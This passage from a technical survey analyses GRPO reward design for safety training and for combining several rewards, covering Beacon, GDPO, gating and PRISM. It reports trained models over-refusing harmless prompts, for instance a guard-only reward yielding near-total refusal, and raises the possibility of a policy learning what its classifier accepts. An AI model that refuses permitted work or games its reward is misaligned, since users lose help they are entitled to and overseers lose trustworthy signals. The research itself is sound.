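### Classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier can recognise harm in wording that nobody listed in advance, but it does not by itself prevent over-refusal. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. When the guard's verdict was the only reward, the trained model became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely high share of requests. Its win rate on a general chat benchmark fell slightly, and its scores in maths, science and programming barely moved,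 so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the problem. A hybrid reward that also penalised refusals avoided the over-refusal and raised the safety score, measured by a different classifier called WildGuard, from about 60 to over 97.

Some classifiers return graded scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, trained models to list possible harms, their consequences and suitable precautions before answering. For the GRPO stage they used the Moderation API, a service that gives an answer a risk score in each of several categories, and set the reward to

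$$R_{\text{safety}}(y) = 1 - \max_c s_c(y)$$

where $s_c(y)$ is the risk score of answer $y$ in category $c$. An answer that scores 0.1 for violence and 0.4 for illegal activity earns 0.6, because only the worst category counts.

They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with WildGuard, which returns only harmful or harmless. On professional-ethics prompts, where judges rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, the model trained on graded scores averaged 1.22 and the one trained on binary verdicts averaged 1.62. Kim and colleagues consider WildGuard better at detecting harm, and attribute the result to the finer scale of the graded scores, which lets GRPO rank the answers in a group. That is plausible for their groups of four, where binary verdicts often all agree. But the two classifiers also differ in other ways, and normalisation can magnify a meaningless difference between two graded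 scores, as described above.

A language-model judge can apply several criteria at once. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), the policy is a guard model that labels a user's query as harmful or harmless and explains why. The judge compares the output with a reference and gives a reward of 1 only if every check passes. When the harmless training queries resembled those from the earlier SFT stage, the policy reached a near-perfect training reward but became less accurate on new harmless queries.

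Both Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues score only the final answer, as REFLECTOR does with its two judges. A rollout that drafts something harmful in its reasoning and then refuses therefore gets the same reward as one that refuses immediately. Because credit applies to the whole trajectory, training reinforces the harmful draft along with the refusal. If the judge also scores the reasoning, training discourages the draft, but a rollout that recovers then gets a lower reward than one that never went wrong.

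### A deduction for refusing harmless prompts

Kim and colleagues also tried a version of their reward that subtracts 0.3 whenever the policy refuses a prompt that a safety judge classed as safe. Without the deduction, the graded reward can favour refusals even on harmless prompts. Suppose three helpful answers each receive 0.98 and one refusal receives 1.00, because a refusal contains even less that the classifier could flag as unsafe. After normalisation, the refusal has an advantage of +1.73 and each helpful answer has −0.58. The deduction lowers the refusal's reward to 0.70 and reverses the signs, giving −1.73 and +0.58.

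The deduction led to what Kim and colleagues call a modest improvement. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly refused 32.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 36.1%, and correctly refused 92.0% of the harmful ones, down from 92.7%.

A larger deduction would probably not have changed much, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of the deduction's size. One likelier explanation is that the safety judge classifies many XSTest-style prompts as unsafe, in which case the deduction never applies. Another is that the policy often refuses in all four rollouts, so all four lose 0.3 and their advantages don't change. In a separate experiment, SFT on only refusals made a 7-billion-parameter model refuse 98% of XSTest's harmless prompts. If it refused each such prompt with that probability, 92% of its groups of four would contain only refusals.

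### When every answer is unsafe

Chen and colleagues study the same problem on harmful prompts, in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Let $p$ be the probability that a rollout for a given prompt is safe. If the $G$ rollouts are independent, they are all safe with probability $p^G$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. These two events exclude each other, so the probability of a mixed group is

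$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

This is the complement of Bay and Yearick's formula for groups with equal rewards. For groups of eight it gives:

| Chance that a rollout is safe | All safe | All unsafe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 66% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 66% | 34% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |

When all eight answers in a group are safe, or all eight are unsafe, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Subtracting the mean reward removes the only difference between the two cases, so the unsafe group provides no signal about what a better answer would be.

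Larger groups would help, but they take a lot of compute. At $p = 0.01$, a group needs 69 rollouts to have an even chance of being mixed. Replacing equal-reward groups, as DAPO does, only moves training towards prompts that the policy already sometimes handles safely. Raising $p$ before training starts is more promising. Zhang and colleagues give this as one purpose of their instruction to reason about safety first, which makes correct answers more common in early rollouts.

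With graded rewards, the answers in an all-unsafe group rarely receive exactly the same reward. The least harmful of eight harmful answers therefore scores above the group mean, and training makes it more likely even though it is harmful.

### How an entropy bonus spreads unsafe answers

Chen and colleagues also found that on difficult harmful prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high during training while those answers became more varied in meaning. They call this unsafe diversification and trace it to the entropy bonus, a term that some GRPO implementations add to the objective. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over possible answers, and the bonus rewards a more even spread to keep the policy exploring.

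When all the advantages are zero, only the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, and the entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda$, still act on the policy. For a single prompt, training then maximises

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda H(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - (\beta+\lambda)\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives the optimum:

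$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}$$

When both weights are positive, $\alpha$ is below 1, so the optimum is flatter than the reference distribution. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and if the reference model gives two harmful answers probabilities of 80% and 20%, the optimum gives them 67% and 33%. The bonus moves probability from common harmful answers to rare ones, and nothing in the objective favours safe answers.

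The theorem requires strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that every answer the policy can reach from its current position is unsafe, that all these answers earn the same reward, and that the reference model gives each of them some probability. They also treat the policy's probabilities as free to take any values. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one harmful prompt can change its answers to another.

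The conclusion follows largely from the assumption that no safe answer is within reach. Suppose instead that the reference model gives 1% probability to a refusal and 99% to a single harmful answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the optimum raises the refusal to 9%, and the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and harmful answers rises from 8% to more than half. If the 99% is spread evenly over a hundred harmful answers, the refusal stays at about 1%, and with more harmful answers it becomes rarer. Whether an entropy bonus helps therefore depends on how many distinct safe and unsafe answers the policy can give.

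Chen and colleagues set the KL and entropy weights to 1.0, whereas DeepSeek's original objective had a KL weight of 0.04 and no entropy bonus. Without the bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the optimum is the reference distribution. Unsafe diversification is therefore a risk of combining GRPO with an entropy bonus, and it may be milder at smaller weights.

### Beacon

Chen and colleagues propose Beacon, a method that adds four parts to GRPO. Two strengthen the safety signal, and two protect answers to harmless prompts.

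Beacon first filters each group of eight rollouts. It ranks them by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the three pairs with the largest gaps in advantage and leaves the other two rollouts out of the GRPO update. If only one of the eight answers is safe, it always stays, along with five of the seven unsafe ones. Filtering cannot help a group whose answers are all unsafe and have equal rewards, because every gap is zero.

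For those groups, Beacon relies on supervised references. Each harmful prompt comes with a safe response, including its reasoning, and the objective adds the average log-probability of that response's tokens. This is ordinary SFT alongside GRPO, and it works whether or not the group is mixed. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) had generated the references by telling the original model that a prompt was harmful and keeping the refusals that a classifier accepted.

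The reward depends on the category of the prompt. A reward model scores each rollout's safety $r_s$, utility $r_u$ and honesty $r_o$, taking both the reasoning and the final answer into account. On harmful prompts the reward is $r_s$ alone. On harmless prompts it is

$$R = \min\left(r_s,\ \frac{r_s+r_u+r_o}{3}\right)$$

Suppose a refusal of a harmless prompt scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for utility and 0.60 for honesty, and a good answer scores 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. The refusal would score higher on safety alone, but this rule gives it a reward of 0.55 and the good answer 0.85. The minimum also prevents a useful but unsafe answer from receiving a reward above its safety score. An answer in an invalid format receives zero in both categories.

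The last part is a KL penalty, applied only to harmless prompts, that keeps the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. Chen and colleagues argue that this limits unnecessary refusals without restraining the changes needed on harmful prompts. However, their full algorithm also applies GRPO's usual KL penalty to all prompts, so it still restrains changes on harmful ones.

### Results and over-refusal

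The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-R1 distillations, smaller open models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its R1 model's output. Each run lasted 4,500 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt and nine prompts per batch. Chen and colleagues compared Beacon with plain GRPO and six SFT methods. They measured harmful answers on three sets of harmful prompts (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak) and over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts. Their safety error is the average of the four rates. In the table, the number in brackets is the over-refusal rate:

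| Model | Before training | Plain GRPO | SFT on safe references | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% (0.8%) | 24.9% (0.8%) | 5.1% (2.8%) | 1.7% (1.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% (0.4%) | 15.5% (2.0%) | 4.5% (1.2%) | 1.9% (1.2%) |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 43.7% (1.2%) | 24.7% (6.4%) | 29.5% (0.4%) | 16.3% (0.4%) |
| DeepSeek distillation, 8B | 39.1% (0.4%) | 16.1% (25.6%) | 19.1% (1.6%) | 6.3% (0.4%) |

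Plain GRPO failed in different ways on different models. On the Qwen3 models, it reduced the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench only moderately, from 38.2% to 32.6% and from 35.1% to 27.7%, and over-refusal hardly changed. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the harmful rate on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%.

On the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, GRPO reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 52.3% to 18.8%, slightly lower than Beacon's 20.9%. But over-refusal on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%, or from one refusal to 64. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks also fell, from 67.7% to 63.3%. The policy evidently received a safety signal in this run, and it generalised from refusing harmful prompts to refusing prompts that resemble them. SFT on bare refusals, one of the six SFT baselines, also caused over-refusal, at a rate of 50.0% on the same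 model.

Beacon had the lowest safety error and the highest average reasoning accuracy on all four models. On Qwen3-8B, it was also the most resistant to attacks. Four automated attack methods succeeded against it 1.3% of the time on average, compared with about 11.8% against GRPO.

The classifier Llama-Guard-3 both selected the safe references and judged the harmful answers in the tests, so Beacon might just have learned what that classifier accepts. Chen and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B evaluation with GPT-6 and with human annotators. The safety error was 2.1% with GPT-6 and 1.9% with the annotators, which largely removes this concern for Qwen3-8B.

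General improvements to GRPO's advantage calculation did not reduce safety errors. On Qwen3-8B, the safety error rate was 16.1% with GDPO and 16.5% with MDP-GRPO, compared with 15.5% with plain GRPO. GDPO and MDP-GRPO change how GRPO scales and combines rewards, so they can do little when the rollouts contain no safe answer to reinforce.

### References or reinforcement learning

Since Beacon trains on safe references, its results could come mostly from imitation. The ablation on Qwen3-8B, which removes parts of the method, gives some evidence:

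| Version | Safety error | XSTest over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.2% | 10.2% | 78.3% |
| Filtering and references | 2.4% | 14.4% | 78.9% |
| Beacon without filtering | 5.4% | 1.4% | 79.2% |
| Beacon without references | 4.7% | 1.6% | 79.5% |
| Beacon without category-aware rewards | 2.0% | 7.8% | 80.0% |
| Beacon without the extra KL penalty | 2.3% | 6.6% | 79.9% |
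| Full Beacon | 1.9% | 1.2% | 80.6% |

Over-refusal changes as the design predicts. The references increase it when nothing protects harmless prompts. The category-aware rewards and the extra KL penalty each reduce it, but both are needed to bring it close to its original level.

Removing the references raises the safety error from 1.9% to 4.7%, still far below plain GRPO's 15.5%. On these numbers, the references account for 2.8 of the 13.6 points by which Beacon beats GRPO. But Lee and colleagues' method, which uses SFT on such references without reinforcement learning, reaches 4.5%, or 85% of Beacon's improvement over the untrained model. On Qwen3-8B, either the references or the rest of Beacon's training achieves most of the improvement alone, and combining them roughly halves the remaining error.

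For the DeepSeek distillations, SFT on references closes less of the gap to Beacon, about 61% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 52% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The rest of the method therefore seems to add more for these models, but without an ablation on them, it is unclear which part is responsible.

Two features of the ablation make it hard to tell precisely how much each component contributes. First, filtering alone apparently cuts GRPO's safety error from 15.5% to 5.2%, although it only drops two of every eight rollouts and cannot create a signal in an all-unsafe group. Such a large effect would be surprising if all-unsafe groups were the main obstacle, as Chen and colleagues argue. Second, the figures for filtering plus references are inconsistent. The reported safety error is 2.4%, but it is an average of four rates, including an over-refusal rate of 14.4%, so it cannot be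 lower than 3.6%.

Another baseline, SFT followed by GRPO, had a safety error of 12.5%, much worse than SFT on references alone. If it used the same references, the GRPO stage undid most of the safety gain from SFT, which would support running the two together, as Beacon does. The ablation does not include the fairest test, which would remove only the GRPO term and keep Beacon's prompts, references and number of steps. The runs by Lee and colleagues are an imperfect substitute because they used a different training schedule and also included SFT on harmless prompts.

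## Combining several rewards

Developers usually want more than one quality in an answer, such as a correct result at a readable length, or a harmless reply that still helps. GRPO needs a single advantage for each rollout, so the training program has to merge the rewards at some point before the update. The main ways to do this are:

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sum, then normalise | Add up each rollout's rewards and apply GRPO to the totals |
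| Normalise, then sum | Compute an advantage from each reward separately and add the advantages, as GDPO does |
| Weight | Multiply each reward or each advantage by a constant before adding |
| Gate | Pay one reward only to rollouts that have earned another |
| Separate policies | Train a policy for each reward and combine their predictions when writing an answer |

Weights and gates work with either order of summing and normalising, so developers often use them together with one of the first two methods.

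### What a summed reward hides

Suppose a group has two rollouts and two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The first rollout earns neither. If the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the rollouts advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, because doubling the gap between the totals also doubles the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, use this example to show that GRPO loses the distinction between earning one reward and earning both. Their values are −0.707 and +0.707 because they use the sample standard deviation.

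In the extreme case of a group of two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Larger groups preserve more information about the differences, but two rollouts in a group with equal total rewards always get equal advantages, whichever rewards make up the totals. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves this for any weighted sum.

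Summing also lets the reward with the widest spread dominate. For two rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which the one on the largest scale accounts for 91% of the total's variance. The total's standard deviation also depends on how the rewards are correlated. If two rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of 1 when they always agree, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.22 when $\rho$ is −0.9. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so it enlarges the advantages when rewards conflict. Hu and colleagues see this as a useful way to adapt the size of the update, while *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*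 (2026) warns that it can amplify noise.

### Normalising each reward first

GDPO computes a separate advantage from each reward and then adds them. If rollout $i$ earns $R_i^{(k)}$ from reward $k$, whose mean and standard deviation in the group are $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, the sum for $n$ rewards is

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{R_i^{(k)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the example with two rollouts, a rollout that earns one more reward than the other now gets +1, and one that earns two more gets +2. In Liu and colleagues' units, these values are 0.707 and 1.414.

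GDPO also favours whichever reward is rarer in the group. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so summed GRPO gives them all an advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct rollout and +0.42 to each of the two well-formatted ones.

GDPO can still give every rollout in a group an advantage of zero. Suppose two rollouts in a group of three earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the two sets of normalised rewards are exact opposites, so they sum to zero for every rollout, and the advantages are zero as they are under GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe this group and write that GDPO gives its rollouts non-zero advantages, which is incorrect when the weights are equal.

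Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce many more, so it discards less information about the rewards, but only experiments can show whether the extra information improves training.

### The batch-wise step

The sum of several advantages can grow with the number of rewards, which would make the updates larger. GDPO therefore normalises once more, this time over every rollout in the batch:

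$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{batch}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the summed advantages, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, as in GRPO. The advantages in each group already average zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing. The step therefore just divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, which *MemCalib* (2026) writes as the root mean square.

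Using one divisor for the whole batch keeps the two-to-one ratio between a group with advantages of −2 and +2 and a group with −1 and +1. Dividing each group by its own standard deviation would make the two groups identical again. When Liu and colleagues left out the batch-wise step, training occasionally failed to converge.

### Setting priorities with weights

In a summed reward, a developer can give correctness priority by multiplying it by 10. Under GDPO this has no effect. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both its deviation from the mean and its standard deviation by $c$:

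$$\frac{cR_i^{(k)}-c\mu_k}{c\sigma_k} = \frac{R_i^{(k)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Weights must therefore apply after each reward has its own advantage, so that the sum becomes

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{R_i^{(k)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because the batch-wise step cancels any factor they share. A developer who switches from summed GRPO to GDPO but leaves the old weights inside the rewards will lose the intended priorities and see no error message.

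Another problem with fixed weights is that rewards stop improving at different times, so *SAW* (2026) proposes weights that vary with the stage of training. In its GRPO run on tool calling, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

### GDPO on tool calling

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with summed GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt. The format reward is 1 if the output contains all the required parts in order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference call, and ranges from −3 to 3. The results are averages over five training runs, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

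| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |

GRPO without division by the standard deviation probably failed to learn the format because the two rewards have different scales. Correctness can vary by six points and format by only one. When all four rollouts are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation makes the remaining difference in format count as much as a difference in correctness would. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the correctness signal from other groups.

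The scales also make GDPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO harder to interpret. Separate normalisation puts the two rewards on the same scale, and a developer could do much the same by rescaling both to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them. Liu and colleagues did not include that simpler fix in the comparison.

### GDPO on maths and code

The maths experiments avoid this problem because both rewards are binary. One pays 1 for a correct answer and the other pays 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1 distillations and a Qwen3 model for 500 steps on a set of 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt. Both methods used DAPO's higher clipping limit, its averaging over tokens and its replacement of equal-reward groups. On AIME 2024, the results were as follows, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets:

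| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek distillation, 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods left all three models less accurate on this test than before training, though GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO. The models had learned to write much shorter answers, which made them less accurate on the hardest problems. Across five maths benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. The evidence that GDPO improves on GRPO is therefore stronger for the length limit, which is the easier requirement, than for accuracy. The AIME differences on the two larger models are also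 smaller than one problem's share of the score.

The training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show a trade-off between the two rewards. Under both methods, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness fell as it rose. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. Under GDPO, correctness kept improving and the longest responses kept getting shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's late decline to imprecise advantages. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out other sources of instability.

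For code, they trained the 7-billion-parameter distillation on 24,000 programming problems. One reward was the share of test cases passed, and another went to responses that stayed within the length limit and passed every test. With these two rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more test cases on four benchmarks than the one trained with GRPO, and produced about as many overlong responses. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two models' pass rates were within a percentage point of each other, but GDPO led to fewer overlong responses and fewer programs with errors on all four benchmarks.

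### When an easy reward dominates

Liu and colleagues tested whether a lower weight on length would make the 7-billion-parameter model put correctness first. They also tried a gated length reward, which pays only if the answer is correct as well as short. In general, a gate replaces a secondary reward $R^{(2)}$ with

$$\tilde{R}^{(2)} = \begin{cases} R^{(2)} & \text{if } R^{(1)} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

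where $R^{(1)}$ is the main reward and $t$ the score it has to reach. The AIME results, again with the share of overlong responses in brackets, were:

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) |
| Gated | 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

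Halving the weight of the ungated reward hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, at least 95% of each model's responses were within the limit, and both models were less accurate than the untrained model (55.4%). Gating the reward raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, to above the untrained level.

A worked example helps to explain why. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one that is too long. Before the batch-wise step, the advantages are:

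| Answer | Number | Summed GRPO | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, length weight 0.5 | GDPO, gated length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 3 | +1.29 | +1.38 | +1.19 | +2.29 |
| Correct but long | 1 | −0.77 | −1.65 | −0.32 | +0.23 |
| Wrong but short | 4 | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.81 | −1.77 |

With equal weights, GDPO discourages the correct but long answer more than the wrong ones. Only one answer breaks the length limit, so normalisation turns that violation into −2.65, which outweighs the +1 for correctness. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues describe this low-variance amplification, and separate normalisation exposes each reward to it. Training encourages the long correct answer only when the length weight is below 0.38, compared with 0.57 for a weighted sum. A moderate cut in the weight may therefore leave that answer's advantage negative.

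With the gate, a wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so every correct answer ranks above every wrong one for any positive weights. The ranking also holds when the program sums the rewards before normalising. *ETR* (2026), which rewards efficient reasoning, builds a similar gate into a single reward of −1 for a wrong answer and 1 plus a weighted bonus for a correct one.

At full length weight, gating helped GRPO less than GDPO. Averaged over the five maths benchmarks, GRPO's accuracy stayed at 68.3% while its share of overlong responses rose from 0.9% to 10.7%. GDPO's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, and its share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 4.9%. Gated GRPO reached 70.6% when the length weight was 0.25, but 20.2% of its responses were then too long, compared with 4.9% for GDPO at similar accuracy.

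### The costs of gating

The gate directly causes the rise in overlong responses. Length no longer affects the reward for wrong answers, so training does not push them to be shorter. A gated reward trains the secondary behaviour only on prompts where the policy already gets the main reward.

If the secondary reward is gated on the main one, the policy learns nothing from either reward on prompts where it never earns the main reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that 18.34% of groups had no successful rollout under a plain binary reward. An ungated secondary reward would still distinguish between the rollouts in these groups. Gating also means that training can reinforce the desired behaviour only when it occurs in a successful rollout. If 20% of rollouts are correct and 10% of those also show the desired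 behaviour, only 15% of groups of eight contain a rollout that earns both rewards.

This is a particular problem when the secondary behaviour is supposed to help the policy succeed. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) trains a driving model that can call tools and consult a memory. The model earns a bonus for citing the memory only when its answer is correct, but some tool use is rewarded even when the answer is wrong. The paper's reason is that gating the tool reward fully on correctness would give no signal on questions the model cannot yet answer, which are the ones it needs the tools for.

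A graded reward is a compromise that ranks correct answers highest but still produces a signal from groups of wrong answers. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026), which trains models to explore graphs step by step, gives 1.0 for a correct answer in the right format and 0.6 for a correct answer in the wrong format. Wrong answers get 0.3 if the model followed the format and found new evidence, 0.2 if it only followed the format and 0.1 if it only gave an answer. However, because of low-variance amplification, a wrong answer that gets 0.3 among seven that get 0.2 has as large an advantage as a single correct answer among seven that get 0.

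Gating also makes errors in the main reward more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer, the answer loses the secondary reward too. This matters little when a program checks a number, but more when a language model judges safety.

### Training a policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, object that GDPO still merges all rewards into one advantage before updating the policy. In the example above, the correct but long answer gets +1 for correctness and −2.65 for length, and the sum discourages the whole rollout, including the sound reasoning. GDPO changes the balance between rewards, but conflicting rewards still offset each other within one update.

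Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. Each positive policy updates on the advantage from its own reward. To write an answer, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}\alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

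The logits $z_k^+$ come from the positive policy for reward $k$, and $z^-$ from the negative policy. The coefficients $\alpha_k$ and $\gamma$ set their influence. A token scores highly if the positive policies favour it and the negative policy does not. PRISM also samples its training rollouts from this combination.

The formula follows from a standard result about training with a KL penalty. For a single reward, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward. The best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is then a product of the single-reward policies, each raised to the power of its weight. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so PRISM can add logits. The derivation applies to whole answers, so combining logits token by token is an approximation.

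Separate full-size models would take a lot of computing resources, so the policies share one language model. Each policy has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of vectors added to the prompt. Updates for the positive policies change both the prefix and the shared model, whereas updates for the negative policy change only its prefix. With three rewards, PRISM has four branches. It processes them in parallel, so it took 2.12 seconds per response, only slightly longer than the 2.01 seconds for an ordinary policy. Total computation still grows with the number of branches.

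Sharing a model weakens the claim that PRISM avoids conflict between rewards. Only the prefixes are fully separate, and the positive policies all update the same model parameters, so their gradients can still interfere.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GDPO, with summed GRPO and with GRPO on the product of the rewards. They first trained models to answer science questions, with binary rewards for correctness and format. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers with both, over two benchmarks:

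| Model | Summed GRPO | Product | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5B | 41.4 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 54.3 | 63.3 | 71.3 as reported, 65.9 recalculated |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

PRISM's reported score of 71.3 appears to contain an error. It uses an average of 58.45 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but the three underlying figures average 47.62. Correcting this reduces PRISM's lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to 2.6. PRISM's large lead on the DeepSeek distillation comes mostly from format. On GPQA, 81.3% of its answers had the right format, compared with 26.3% of GDPO's, while accuracy was 33.0% for PRISM and 28.3% for GDPO.

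On tool calling, PRISM was correct in 53.5% of cases and GDPO in 52.1%. By a stricter measure, which also requires the call to be in the specified format, GDPO was slightly ahead, at 36.4% to 36.2%. When Liang and colleagues replaced PRISM's separate positive policies with a shared one, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, or to 34.4% by the stricter measure. Separating the policies therefore seems to help, but only by one or two percentage points.

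PRISM's clearer advantage is that developers can change the priorities without retraining. In a test with three rewards, Liang and colleagues gave one positive policy a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. The model scored highest on the measure corresponding to whichever reward had the larger weight. A GDPO model would need a new training run for each setting.

### Independent tests of GDPO

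Liang and colleagues also compared GDPO with summed GRPO. On tool calling, GDPO raised correct format from 64.4% to 93.8% and strict accuracy from 27.8% to 36.4%, a larger gain than Liu and colleagues found. On the science questions, it made little difference to the two Qwen models. However, Liang and colleagues' formula for GDPO applies the final normalisation within each group instead of across the batch. If their program does the same, they tested a version that discards the difference between outscoring another response on one reward and outscoring it on two.

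*Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of the order of the steps more cleanly. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with the same prompts, optimiser and random seeds, and kept the overall size of the advantages about the same. Accuracy held its peak with separate normalisation, but peaked early and then drifted down when the rewards were added before normalisation, which the paper attributes to the reward with the larger variance dominating the sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also favours GDPO. It trained an image generator with two rewards, a yes-or-no checklist for following the prompt and a score for human preference. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while GDPO improved both.

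Hu and colleagues found that GDPO had little benefit over summed GRPO in programming. They trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models with seven rewards and measured the share of problems solved at the first attempt on four benchmarks. The two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3% on the largest. They treat the weights as part of the rewards, giving 0.05 for correct format and 0.60 for passing every test. If they also did this in the GDPO runs, normalisation cancelled the weights, and correct format counted as much as a working program.

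Their method, CorrGRPO, keeps the summed reward but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, so a reward with a large scale no longer dominates the divisor. The new divisor changes the size of each group's update but not the relative advantages of the rollouts within it. CorrGRPO beat summed GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points, so preserving more detail about each reward, as GDPO does, is not the only way to improve on GRPO.

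*What Broke & Why* gives the least favourable report of GDPO. It lists GDPO as an idea that failed and recommends gating on correctness when the training reward rises but test results fall. It describes one practitioner's runs on a few GPUs, so it is weak evidence about GDPO in general.

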